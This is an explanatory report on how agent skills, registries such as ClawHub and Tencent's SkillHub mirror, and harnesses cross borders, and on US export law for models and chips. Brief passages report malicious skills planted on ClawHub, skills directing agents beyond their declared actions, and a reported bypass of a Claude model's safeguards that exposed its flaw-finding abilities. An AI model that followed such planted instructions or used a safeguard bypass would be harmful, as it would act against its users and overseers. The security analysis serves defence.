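# Agent Skills, Prompts and Tool Packages Across Borders, and the Limits of National AI Rules

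## What agent packages are and how they differ from model weights

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task through several steps and acts through software tools. It can search files, run programs, fill in forms and send requests to other services. Its core is a model, usually a large language model, whose abilities lie in its weights, the numbers learned in training. A program called the harness feeds text to the model, carries out the actions specified in the model's output, returns the results and repeats the loop until the task ends. People then add written instructions, small scripts, connections to outside services and the like to make the agent better at particular jobs. "Agent package" is a convenient general term for all of these additions and the harness code.

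Agent packages matter to AI governance because they cross borders easily. Many are short text files or small programs under licences that let anyone copy them, and a person in one country can download one from another country in minutes. Most national AI rules apply to things that are larger and scarcer. How serious this mismatch is depends partly on what a package contains. The easiest kind to examine is the skill, a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads when a task calls for it.

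### Inside a skill

Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, devised the skill format while working on Claude Code, its programming agent. According to Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026), the agent handled general knowledge work well but often lacked the procedural knowledge that business tasks need. Anthropic's solution was a folder with one required file, SKILL.md. Under Agent Skills' *Specification*, which defines the format, this file opens with a short header and continues with instructions in ordinary prose, which the author may arrange in any way. The header requires only a name of up to 64 characters and a description of up to 1,024. The folder can also contain scripts, reference documents, templates and data files.

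Here is an invented skill that converts American recipes to metric units. Its folder, metric-recipes, holds the file below, along with a script and a table of ingredient densities. The labels are comments.

```
---
# HEADER
name: metric-recipes      # identifier, same as the folder's name
# description: the only other text the agent sees at startup
description: Converts recipes from US cups and ounces to grams
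  and millilitres. Use when a recipe gives amounts in cups.
license: MIT                          # optional: terms for copying
allowed-tools: Read Bash(python3:*)   # optional: pre-approved tools
---

<!-- INSTRUCTIONS: loaded only when a task matches -->
1. Find every amount in cups, ounces or spoons.
2. Run scripts/convert.py on each one.           <!-- SCRIPT -->
3. If the script does not cover an ingredient, look it up in
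   references/densities.md.                      <!-- REFERENCE -->
4. Round to the nearest 5 grams.

Example: "1 cup sugar" becomes "200 g sugar".
```

### From installation to use

Installing a skill means putting its folder where the agent can find it. At startup the harness copies the name and description of every installed skill into the system prompt, the text that the model receives before any request. The rest of metric-recipes stays on the disk. Each name and description together take about 100 tokens (a token is a fragment of text, on average somewhat shorter than an English word), so fifty skills take about 5,000.

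Suppose the user now pastes in a pancake recipe with two cups of flour. The model compares the request with the descriptions and judges whether one fits. *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, a security analysis by Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, points out that this choice rests on the model's reading of text that the skill's author wrote. The model has no table of verified identifiers to guide it. If a description fits, the agent reads all of SKILL.md. The format's guidelines recommend keeping that file under 500 lines and 5,000 tokens and moving longer material into separate files.

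The agent opens those separate files only when it needs them. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes a real skill for PDF documents. The skill's main file points to a second one, forms.md, which Claude reads only when it has a form to fill in. The folder also contains a Python script that extracts the form's fields. Claude can run it without loading either the script or the PDF into its context, the text available to the model as it works. This saves space, and the script works the same way every time, but it also means the model acts on the script's output without having seen its code.

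A skill has no permissions of its own and operates with the agent's. If the agent may delete files and open network connections, an active skill's instructions can direct it to do both, regardless of what the skill's description says. Li and colleagues call the set of all actions available to the agent *A* and the set of actions the skill declares *D*. The format doesn't confine the skill to *D*, so the skill can use any action in *A*. For metric-recipes, *D* is reading files and running Python, while *A* on a programmer's laptop may include nearly anything the programmer can do.

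The size of *A* depends on the harness and its settings. On Anthropic's programming interface, a SKILL.md runs inside a sandbox, a walled-off environment. The same file runs with the user's full local privileges under Claude Code unless the user turns on Claude Code's isolation modes. The user's approval at installation covers every later session, even if the author rewrites the instructions, and malicious packages have exploited this gap.

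The specification marks the allowed-tools line in the header as experimental and does not require harnesses to enforce it. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code applies the field when it authorises tool use, whereas Anthropic's own toolkit for building agents does not read it. OWASP's *Skill Development Best Practices*, a guide from a software-security foundation, advises authors to declare narrow permissions, such as read access to one folder. The specification has no permissions field, so these declarations take effect only if a harness enforces them. In *Agent Skills*, a note written the day after the standard came out, the developer Simon Willison (2025) called the specification "deliciously tiny" and "quite heavily under-specified". This looseness makes the format easy to adopt, but it also leaves each harness maker to decide how much a skill may do.

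### Prompts, connectors and harness code

A prompt is text that a user or developer gives the model directly. Anthropic's *Agent Skills*, a page of product documentation, describes prompts as instructions for one-off tasks within a conversation, while a skill is stored on disk and loads whenever a task matches. Some standing instructions fall in between, such as those in AGENTS.md, a file convention from OpenAI. The file gives coding agents guidance about one project, and the agent reads it at every start. The text can be identical in all three cases. Anyone could paste the body of metric-recipes into a chat window and get much the same help. A skill differs from a prompt in how it is stored and loaded, so a rule that covered skills but not prompts would be easy to evade.

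A tool connector is software that lets an agent call an outside service or program, such as a calendar or a company database. The main standard is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body under the Linux Foundation, describes as a universal protocol for connecting models to tools, data and applications. Before MCP appeared in November 2024, connecting *M* applications to *N* tools could take *M* × *N* separate pieces of software. With a shared protocol, each application and each tool needs only one, or *M* + *N* in all. For ten applications and fifty tools, that is 60 pieces instead of 500. A connector offers a fixed set of operations with defined inputs, whereas a skill offers free text. The two are often used together. For example, a connector can give the agent access to a database, while a skill explains how the accounts department wants its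 quarterly report.

They also differ in who can switch them off. Some connectors run on the user's own machine, but many depend on a live server whose operator can shut it down. ChatGPT Plugins, an earlier kind of add-on, ran entirely on their providers' servers. OpenAI reviewed every plugin before listing it, and ended the scheme on 9 April 2024. No company could end skills that way, because when a marketplace removes a skill, copies remain in other repositories and on the machines of people who installed it.

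Harness code is a working program that someone has to maintain, and it is the largest of these additions. The payments company Block released goose, an open-source harness that runs on a user's own machine and works with any language model. A skill needs a harness that can find it and open its files, and the harness needs a model. A user can replace any one of the three and keep the other two.

### One format, many makers

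Anthropic launched skills as a feature of its own products on 16 October 2025. Within weeks, outside developers had published thousands of them on the code-hosting site GitHub and written loaders for rival agents. On 18 December 2025 Anthropic published the format as an open standard, which anyone may implement. On 22 October 2026 it gave the standard, with its name and web domain, to the Agentic AI Foundation. Engineers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies now maintain the standard as individuals, and nobody has to join the foundation to use it. On the day it received the standard, the foundation also accepted a platform for running agents in sandboxes from the Chinese company Alibaba (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

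More than 70 agent platforms read the format, including ChatGPT, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and VS Code. The showcase on the standard's website, Agent Skills, also lists Google's Gemini CLI, Vibe from the French company Mistral, and TRAE from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Several entries, such as OpenHands and goose, are harnesses that accept models from any maker. So a skill written in Ohio for Claude can run in Shanghai without its author's knowledge, on a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

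Skills are portable in practice, at least within companies. Engineers at Block share an internal library of hundreds of skills and use them with goose, Codex, Claude and Amp, as Jones reports in *Agent Skills*, the foundation's post welcoming the standard. Jones adds that the agent still needs the right access and capabilities for the task. Some skills also have narrower requirements, which can be listed in the optional compatibility field, such as "Requires git, docker, jq, and access to the internet". A skill file is therefore almost completely portable, but its results vary with the model and the harness.

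### Packages beside weights

Agent packages differ from model weights first in size. A 5,000-token SKILL.md file takes up about 20 kilobytes, at roughly four characters per token. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, or seven million times as much. Leading models can be even larger.

| | Skill | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Size | About 20 kilobytes for a main file at the recommended limit; scripts and data add to this | 140 gigabytes for 70 billion weights at two bytes each; far less for small models |
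| Cost to make | A person's working time; no programming needed for the instructions | For leading models, long training runs on thousands of specialised chips |
| Special hardware | None to write, store or copy; the model that uses the skill needs its own | Specialised chips to train, and usually to run a large model at useful speed |
| Copying | Seconds, by download or by pasting text | Hours on an ordinary connection for a large open-weight model; closed models stay on their makers' servers |
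| Translating | Anyone fluent in both languages, or a model, can translate the instructions | Nothing to translate; changing the model's behaviour in a language takes further training |
| Models from different makers | Usually works with many, with varying results | The weights are themselves one maker's model |

Sizes vary within both columns. The skill format sets no limit on the size of the whole folder, and Anthropic calls the amount of material a skill can bundle "effectively unbounded", since the agent need not read all of it. Some models are small enough to run on a phone. Google's AI Edge Gallery runs open models on mobile devices and also reads skills. Connectors and harnesses fall between the columns because making them requires programming knowledge, but they are as easy to copy as any other software.

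Translation is part of how a package crosses a border. In metric-recipes, a translator could put the description and instructions into Chinese and leave the script as it is. Only the name has to stay in lower-case Latin letters, digits and hyphens. The translated skill would still work, but its text would share almost no words with the original, so it would be hard to find by searching for the original's wording.

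Skills are also easier to inspect than model weights. Nobody can tell what a model will do by reading its weights, but a skill is plain text, and an inspector could read metric-recipes in a minute. Reading a skill still does not fully show what an agent will do with it, since the same instructions can produce different behaviour with a different model or request. Li and colleagues note that defenders who check a skill before installing it cannot learn from its contents everything those contents will lead an agent to do. A skill also does nothing without a model, so finding out how much of an agent's ability comes from the package requires experiments.

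### Open licences and registries

Copyright law in most countries forbids copying a work without the author's permission. An open licence gives that permission to everyone in advance. The MIT licence, one of the most common, lets anyone use, copy, change, publish and sell the work if they keep the copyright notice and licence text with each copy. It also disclaims all warranties and the author's liability. It doesn't restrict where or for what purpose the work is used, so users abroad have the same permission as users in the author's own country.

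Authors can name a licence in a skill's header, but the field is optional and some skills are proprietary. Quivly, which publishes skills for customer-support engineers, offers a starter template on GitHub that already includes the line "license: MIT", so a new skill made from it carries an open licence unless its author removes the line. The specification is also open, under the Apache 2.0 and CC BY 4.0 licences.

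A registry is a site where people publish, search for and install packages. The best-known registry for skills is skills.sh. According to Jones, authors listed a million skills there in seven months, and users installed them nearly 280 million times. Anthropic gives the same two figures for skills in general, which suggests that its figures cover only this registry and leave out skills shared in other ways. Companies such as Block also run private registries for their staff. Registries make packages easy to find and update, but people can also share a skill without one, as an email attachment or a link to a folder. Anyone may also create a mirror by copying all of a registry's openly licensed contents to servers elsewhere.

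National AI rules apply mainly to the chips that train and run models, the models themselves, the services that offer AI to users, and the companies that build or sell it. The metric-recipes folder needs no special chip and contains no model. It becomes part of a service only when somebody runs it in one, and its author may be a single person with no company. A connector on a live server is closer to these categories, because somebody operates it and can be ordered to stop.

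## How packages have moved between countries: the ClawHub mirrors and other cases

The best-documented case of agent packages crossing a border in bulk occurred in March 2026, when the Chinese company Tencent copied thousands of skills from ClawHub, a registry for OpenClaw. OpenClaw is an open-source agent by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger, whom OpenAI has since hired. It runs on the user's own machine and connects to email, calendars and messaging apps (Fortune, 2026). Chinese users adopted it quickly. Tech Newsday's *Tencent backs OpenClaw after scraping dispute with creator* (2026) mentions reports of nearly 1,000 people queuing at Tencent's Shenzhen headquarters to have it installed.

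ClawHub grew just as fast, from 33,399 skills on 20 March to 65,175 on 22 June, according to counts from dated snapshots of the registry in *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026).

### Tencent's SkillHub

Tencent called its copy SkillHub. In *Tencent Cloud 'Reduced' the Lobster King's Load by 180 GB*, a critical account, the software developer Feng reports that Tencent put more than 13,000 skills on its own servers, with a small note naming ClawHub as the source. That may have been nearly everything ClawHub held when Tencent made the copy, since the registry was growing by thousands of skills a week. Feng dates the launch to 11 March, but Tencent was already quoting figures for a full first week on 12 March, so the site had probably opened some days earlier.

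Steinberger heard about SkillHub on the social network X. "They copy yet they don't support the project in any way," he wrote on 12 March, as quoted in Caixin's *Tencent Denies Copying Claims by OpenClaw Creator* (2026). He added that people had once emailed him to complain that his rate limits, which cap automated requests, kept them from scraping ClawHub fast enough. He also said Tencent was pushing his server costs into five figures.

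Tencent responded the same afternoon, describing SkillHub as a local mirror that improved access for users in China and crediting ClawHub. TechNode reports that SkillHub served about 180 gigabytes in its first week but drew only about 1 gigabyte from ClawHub, through requests sent one at a time. BestHub's *Tencent Accused of Copying OpenClaw's SkillHub* also gives Tencent's figure of 870,000 downloads.

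If those users had gone to ClawHub instead, Steinberger's servers would have carried the 180 gigabytes, so the mirror may well have saved the project money once it was running. But Tencent's figures leave out any copying before the mirror launched. One gigabyte of traffic can't explain a five-figure bill, and other people were scraping ClawHub too. The public exchange doesn't show how much of the cost came from Tencent.

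Tencent was probably entitled to make the copy. ClawHub's listings carry the MIT-0 licence, which removes the MIT licence's requirement to keep the copyright notice. One listing, *Docker Mirror*, is labelled "Free to use, modify, and redistribute. No attribution required." Steinberger's complaint was about money and courtesy. Chan (2026), in *騰訊「抄襲」變「金主」？* ("Tencent goes from 'copycat' to 'patron'?"), quotes his view that transparency meant working with the project, "not launching a mirror without even sending an email". Steinberger did not oppose a Chinese version as such, and he invited Tencent to donate or help with maintenance.

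Tencent took up the offer within days. By the evening of 16 March, it and its cloud unit were on OpenClaw's list of sponsors, according to Caixin's *Tencent Joins OpenClaw Sponsors After Data-Scraping Spat With Founder* (2026). SkillHub stayed online and became more than a mirror. On 16 July, Tencent added SkillPay, a system for selling skills to agents' users, according to *腾讯SkillHub上线Agent付费技能商业化平台SkillPay* in the Chinese financial daily Securities Times (证券时报).

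### The official Chinese mirror

OpenClaw announced its own Chinese mirror on 1 April. According to TechNode's *OpenClaw launches official China mirror with infrastructure support from ByteDance* (2026), a notice on the site describes it as a localised skills site built on ClawHub with ByteDance's infrastructure. Under the notice, ByteDance provides only technical support, makes no guarantees and takes no responsibility for the mirror's availability.

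ByteDance's cloud unit, Volcano Engine (also called Volcengine), described a larger role for itself. Caixin's *ByteDance's Volcengine Powers AI Growth with OpenClaw Partnership* (2026) reports that on 2 April it presented plans to "co-build" the mirror. BCCCI's *ByteDance-backed Volcano Engine says Doubao model hits 120t daily tokens* reports that it also said it had partnered with Steinberger, the project's founder. So he had agreed to this mirror, unlike SkillHub. It is less clear who operates it. A regulator looking for the responsible company would find ByteDance described as a co-builder in its own publicity but only as a technical supporter on the site.

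### What changes when a registry is mirrored

Suppose the author of metric-recipes, the invented recipe skill, publishes it on ClawHub, and both Chinese sites copy it. The text is the same on all three sites, but its surroundings differ.

| | ClawHub | SkillHub | Official Chinese mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who hosts it | The OpenClaw project | Tencent | ByteDance supplies the infrastructure |
| Who reviews it | Automated scanners, users who file reports, and moderators | Largely undocumented | Undocumented |
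| Effect of a deletion on ClawHub | Downloads stop | Undocumented | Undocumented |
| Whether the skill's author knows | Yes, the author published it there | No known notice to authors | No known notice to authors |

Any signed-in user can report a skill on ClawHub. According to OpenClaw's documentation, ClawHub automatically hides a skill after more than three different users report it, and moderators can then restore it, delete it or ban its publisher. These checks matter because attackers have planted malicious skills on ClawHub, and some evaded its scanners, according to Unit 42's *OpenClaw's Skill Marketplace and the Emerging AI Supply Chain Threat*. There is only weak evidence that SkillHub has a separate review. AIStart's *SkillHub*, an entry in an outside directory of AI tools, says Tencent has vetted a selection of 50 skills for security, which would be less than half a percent of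 the 13,000.

Suppose a ClawHub moderator deletes metric-recipes. Anyone who requests the deleted version from ClawHub gets an error code meaning the file is gone. A mirror that already has the file can keep serving it until its operator checks for deletions. OpenClaw's *HTTP API*, the technical guide for programs that read the registry, asks outside directories to link back to the original listing and not to mirror hidden or blocked content. Its reuse terms don't explicitly require anyone to delete a copy if ClawHub later blocks the original, and they don't set a schedule for checking.

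This could affect a fairly large number of skills. Of the 65,175 skills that Xiong and Zhang saw on 22 June, 1,601 were no longer visible on 14 July. The skills' authors may simply have withdrawn some of them, but a mirror that copied everything on 22 June and never checked again would still have been offering all 1,601. OpenClaw's public archive of skill files on GitHub also became inaccessible between March and June, but Xiong and Zhang, who work in Australia, still have the copy they made on 20 March.

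A security fix is harder to pass on than a deletion because someone has to write it first. ClawHub's *Moderation and Account Safety* states that the registry does not patch other people's skills. If the metric-recipes script has a flaw, its author must publish a new version and each mirror must then fetch it. Many authors never publish a second version. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) examined software engineering skills on several marketplaces and found 969 on ClawHub with only one version. ClawHub was the only marketplace in the study that provided version information. Without it, a user can't easily tell whether a copy includes the latest fix.

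A skill's author may not know that it has been copied. The MIT-0 license doesn't require anyone to tell the author, and ClawHub counts only downloads from its own servers, so the 870,000 downloads from SkillHub would not have appeared in authors' statistics. An author who finds a dangerous mistake can therefore warn ClawHub's users but miss everyone who installed the skill from a mirror.

Users can also lose track of which registry their agent uses, because a skill can change it. One listing, *Clawhub Mirror*, redirects the ClawHub program to other addresses. ClawHub warns users to install it only if they want future skill operations to go through those addresses. By 13 March, the day after the dispute broke out, ClawHub was listing *find-skills-in-tencent-skillhub* (2026), a skill that searches Tencent's copy, and an automated review had rated it benign.

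### Skills written in China

Packages also move out of China. Tencent publishes skills on GitHub for developers who want to add its audio and video calling service to an app. The *Tencent-RTC* page on SkillsMP, a site that indexes skills from GitHub, lists 12 of them. The description of one includes trigger phrases in English and Chinese, such as "get started" and "帮我接入" ("help me connect"), so an agent can pick the skill for a request in either language. The skills are clearly meant for users both in China and abroad, although the listing does not show where people have used them.

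Packages by smaller authors move between countries without any such planning. ClawHub's *Openclaw Skills Setup Cn* is a Chinese-language skill that helps Chinese users install ClawHub and find skills. At least two other sites have relisted it. LLMBase's *Openclaw Skills Setup Cn OpenClaw Skill* reproduces the Chinese instructions, while ClawKit describes the skill in English. Both give an installation command that uses ClawHub, so deleting the skill from ClawHub would break the command on both sites. People could still read and use the instructions on LLMBase.

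A mirror meant for one country can reach users elsewhere. In an English-language manual, the hardware maker Yahboom presents ClawHub and SkillHub one after the other and calls SkillHub the Chinese mirror site.

### Harnesses inside hosted products

Companies can also take a foreign harness and run it as a service. CnTechPost's *ByteDance joins OpenClaw race with launch of cloud-based ArkClaw* (2026) reports that on 9 March ByteDance launched ArkClaw, a version of OpenClaw that runs on its cloud and needs no installation. Alibaba, Tencent, JD.com and Baidu also adopted OpenClaw or versions of it. Claw Times, a small news site about OpenClaw, reports that ByteDance sells ArkClaw internationally under its BytePlus brand and mentions developer workshops in Southeast Asia. If so, a Chinese company is now selling a product based on an Austrian's open-source project to customers in third countries.

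The operator of a hosted product can shut it down, as Tencent will do with QClaw, its assistant in the OpenClaw family, at midnight on 24 December 2026, according to TechNode's *Tencent's QClaw to stop operating on December 24* (2026). The closure does not affect OpenClaw itself, which people can keep running on their own machines.

The harness can also remain in use in a country after the model's maker has withdrawn. In September 2025 Anthropic announced that it would stop serving companies under majority Chinese ownership. Volcano Engine quickly offered developers a migration plan that let them use Claude Code with its cloud. It also offered free tokens and ByteDance's agent, TRAE, as an alternative. Anthropic could close accounts for its models, but developers could still run Claude Code on their laptops by connecting it to another service.

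### Forks and translations

A fork is a copy that somebody changes and publishes separately. Forks of skills are very common, and few authors declare them. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills*, compared the headers, instructions and code of 137,470 skills from SkillsMP and found that 66.8% closely resembled at least one other skill in the collection. In 95.3% of the 1.06 million matching pairs, the two skills came from different authors. Another developer's repository contained an exact 20,056-character copy of an Anthropic skill for Word documents.

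These figures measure similarity between authors, not movement between countries, and similarity alone does not prove who copied whom. They do show how hard it would be to follow a package once it spreads beyond the place where it was first published. Skills usually carry no record of their origin, registries do not track copying, and forks change over time. *From Registry to Repository* (2026) found that authors often write a skill for one agent, such as Claude, and that later changes mostly adapt it to another, such as OpenAI's Codex.

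Translation makes a copied skill even harder to connect to its original. Zhu and colleagues list translation as one way authors turn a copied skill into a new one, but their method relies heavily on shared words and would probably miss many translations. They may therefore have undercounted skills copied from one language into another.

A translator often needs to change very little. The Chinese-language catalogue *Agent Skills 资源库* ("Agent Skills resource library") lists Anthropic's skill for designing web pages and a programming guide from the US company Vercel, both with descriptions in Chinese. Chinese readers can find the packages through these descriptions, and a model that knows both languages can follow the original English instructions while answering in Chinese.

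### Five routes

Packages can also leave a country when the company that makes them relocates, as when Manus, an agent maker, moved from China to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it. Relocation is the last of five main routes, which differ in how easily authorities in the receiving country can find someone to deal with.

| Route | What happens | Whom the receiving country can find |
|---|---|---|
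| Mirroring | An operator copies a registry to servers in another country | The mirror's operator, though a notice may leave its role unclear |
| Forking | Someone changes a package and publishes it separately | The new publisher, who may be only a username |
| Translation | Someone puts the instructions or description into another language | The translator or catalogue, if anyone recognises the text as a copy |
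| Bundling into a hosted product | A company runs the package on its servers and offers it as a service | The company, which can also switch the service off |
| Relocation of a company | The developers move abroad with their code | The company itself, though its former home country may also claim authority over it |

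## The view that controls belong on models and computing power: US export law

By the time anyone notices a harmful skill, it may already have forks, translations and copies on several mirrors. One response is to control the models and chips that packages run on, rather than the packages themselves. By deciding who gets these models and chips, a government indirectly limits who can make full use of a package.

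The most powerful holder of this view is the US government. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, controls exports of civilian goods that also have military uses. In November 2026 it restricted foreign data centres that rent out advanced chips, and gave its reasons in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Such computing power, it wrote, can "train and run advanced SI models capable of supporting military- and intelligence-related activities". Its examples include weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which BIS now uses in place of "artificial intelligence" under an executive order.)

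Some companies that such controls would bind also accept part of the argument. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic protested one export control but wrote that "the government should have the ability to block unsafe deployments". It wanted the government to do this through a statutory process with clear rules and a technical basis.

### The argument from scarcity

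The case for controlling models and computing power rests mostly on how few companies a regulator would have to supervise, perhaps a few dozen, all with offices and lawyers. Only a few companies can afford to train a leading model, and fewer still make the chips. By contrast, anyone can add to the million skills on skills.sh in an afternoon, and many who do are known only by a username. Chips are also physical objects, so customs officers can count them and nobody can copy them as they would a file.

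The regulator also wouldn't have to guess which packages will turn out to be dangerous. Suppose someone publishes a skill that makes agents much better at breaking into computer networks. A rule about skills works only if officials find the file, its forks and its Chinese translation. If the skill needs a leading model to work well, a control on the model covers every version, including ones nobody has written yet.

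Chips matter after training too, because every running agent uses computing time. A group with few chips can run few agents, however good its skills are. BIS recognized this in November, when it described the computing power it wanted to restrict as enough for "training or running" advanced models.

All of this depends on the country controlling the models that people use. If users can download similar weights from elsewhere, the skill will run on those, and some critics argue that denying access only drives people to open models. In *AI Export Controls*, a student note in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Cremean (2025) argues that controls on AI hardware bring limited benefits even when officials run them efficiently, and that many controls on AI software would not work. Export policy can also change. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced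 Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chip exports to China.

### How the export regulations work

Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018, and BIS applies it through the Export Administration Regulations. An exporter first determines whether an item is "subject to" the regulations. If it is, the exporter checks whether it appears on the Commerce Control List, where every entry has a classification number, and then considers where the item is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

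The regulations cover items in the United States and US-origin items anywhere. They also cover some foreign-made items that contain controlled US parts or are made using certain US technology. Most unlisted items need no licence for most destinations. But, as Cremean explains, unlisted US items are still subject to the controls on particular users and uses. For example, an ordinary laptop can need a licence if it is going to a restricted customer.

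The regulations divide items into physical goods, software and technology. Software means programs. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, the statute defines technology as information "necessary for the development, production or use" of something else. A program for designing chips is software, while an engineer's notes on how to manufacture them are technology.

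Under US export law, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export." Foreign persons include foreign companies and anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the legal questions of 2026, points out that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer executes. An engineer can learn how a program works by reading its source code, but can learn very little from object code without laborious reverse engineering.

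Under section 734.7, software and technology are no longer subject to the regulations once they are published, meaning that the public can obtain them and pass them on without restriction. Posting them on an open website is enough. There are a few exceptions, including one for some encryption software. The Harvard essay connects the exclusion with the First Amendment's protection of free access to information.

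### A published skill and a private one

The Python script in metric-recipes is software. The prose in SKILL.md is harder to classify because a human reads it as a short manual, but an agent follows it almost as if it were a program.

A skill posted on ClawHub needs no export licence, whatever its classification, because the site's MIT-0 licence lets anyone pass it on and it therefore counts as published. Tencent's bulk copying probably raised no issue under these regulations, even where the skills' authors were American. Apart from the listed exceptions, the exclusion for published material does not depend on how useful or dangerous the material is. A public skill for finding software flaws would have the same status as one for converting cups to grams. The status of a paid skill is less clear if its licence forbids buyers to redistribute it.

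If a firm in Ohio writes a longer version of metric-recipes and keeps it private, that version is subject to the regulations. Whether the firm needs a licence depends on what it does with the folder.

| What the firm does | Is it an export? | Does it need a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| Emails the skill to a bakery in Shanghai | Yes | No, since nothing in the skill is on the control list |
| Emails the skill to a Chinese military-intelligence unit | Yes | Yes, because of the user |
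| Gives the script to a visiting Chinese colleague in Ohio | Yes, a deemed export of source code | No, since the script is not on the control list |
| Lets the bakery use the skill through an agent on a US server | No, under BIS's published opinions | No |

A position that BIS has held since 2009 covers the hosted agent. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, a foreigner's use of software on a US server is not an export as long as the user cannot download the software and receives no code, licence key or controlled technology. Offering the same software for download abroad counts as an export.

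A skill's contents can also affect whether exporting it needs a licence. If the Ohio firm wrote a skill explaining how to build a machine on the control list, the instructions could be controlled technology, and sending them to Shanghai might need a licence. The same would apply to a printed manual. BIS can also send an exporter an "is informed" letter, a notice that a particular export now needs a licence. Section 744.22(b), one of the provisions that let it do so, covers any item subject to the regulations, so BIS could in principle use it against a private skill but not a published one.

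BIS could try to add skills to the control list, but the statute would make this difficult to justify. Cremean describes three factors that officials must weigh before they control an emerging technology: its development abroad, the control's effect on development in the United States, and how well the control would limit the technology's spread. All three weigh against controlling skills. Chinese developers already write their own, a licensing duty for unpublished text files would burden American authors, and anyone could avoid the control by publishing. The case for controlling closed weights is much stronger, because few foreign companies have equivalents and the developer can keep the only copies at home.

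### The 2025 rule on model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, on 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule was mostly about chips, but it also created an entry on the control list, 4E091, for the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". "Dual-use" means having both civilian and military uses. The entry applied to models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations and exempted published weights.

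A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100, would need more than 3,000 years to perform 10^26 operations. Ten thousand such chips running continuously would need nearly four months.

No skill could meet the rule's threshold of 10^26 training operations, whatever it enabled an agent to do. Writing or installing metric-recipes takes no training operations, because the model's weights stay the same and the agent only reads some extra text. The rule did not count the operations used for reading, and they are few in any case. A model with 70 billion weights performs roughly two operations per weight for each token, so reading a full-length SKILL.md of 5,000 tokens takes 2 × 70 billion × 5,000, or 7 × 10^14 operations. The agent would have to read the file about 140 billion times to reach 10^26.

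Supporters of the rule could reasonably reply that it was never meant to cover skills, since a skill is useless to someone who can't get the model it was written for. The exemption for open weights is a bigger problem for them, because a user could add any published skill to any published model and the rule would cover neither. So the rule restricted agents only to the extent that closed models were better than open models that had been improved with packages.

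BIS never enforced the rule. According to the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the rule took effect on 13 January 2025 but gave companies until 15 May to comply. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind and replace the rule, and would not enforce it in the meantime. Commerce had only issued a press release, and 4E091 stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, though some accounts, including the Harvard essay, treat the announcement as the rescission. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the GAO whether the press release was itself a rule that agencies must submit to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the GAO found the decision not to enforce was such a rule, but considered the planned rescission too unfinished to review.

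BIS rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that this removed 4E091, the control list's entry for model weights. Unpublished American weights would still fall under the controls on particular users and uses, like any other unlisted item.

### The Fable and Mythos letters

In June 2026, while 4E091 was still in the regulations but not in use, Commerce controlled two models by other means. Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an "is informed" letter to Anthropic on 12 June, shortly after the company released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* says the two were the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had some safeguards lifted and went to fewer users.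 Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign person access to either model anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern. Mayer Brown, citing press reports, writes that an American company had contacted senior officials about a way to bypass the model's safeguards. Researchers had reportedly used it to access the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic described the technique as narrow and said that the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the matter down, but the government had given it only verbal evidence, so outsiders had little way to check either account.

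The order was about foreigners, but Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from Americans, so it switched off both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order "unprecedented". Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

Commerce cited two legal grounds for requiring Anthropic to get a licence to serve any foreign person. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will serve military intelligence in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for this concern, but the firm knows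 of no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose.

Members of Congress from both parties were uneasy too. In a letter dated 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four House members asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind the order. They asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities and remained in public use. If so, the order would have done little to keep those abilities from foreigners. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the statute's process for identifying an emerging technology, which involves other agencies and public notice. According to S&P Global (2026), BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required.

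On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that had used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government in federal court in Washington. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the statute, and that the model and its outputs were "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some trade sanctions.

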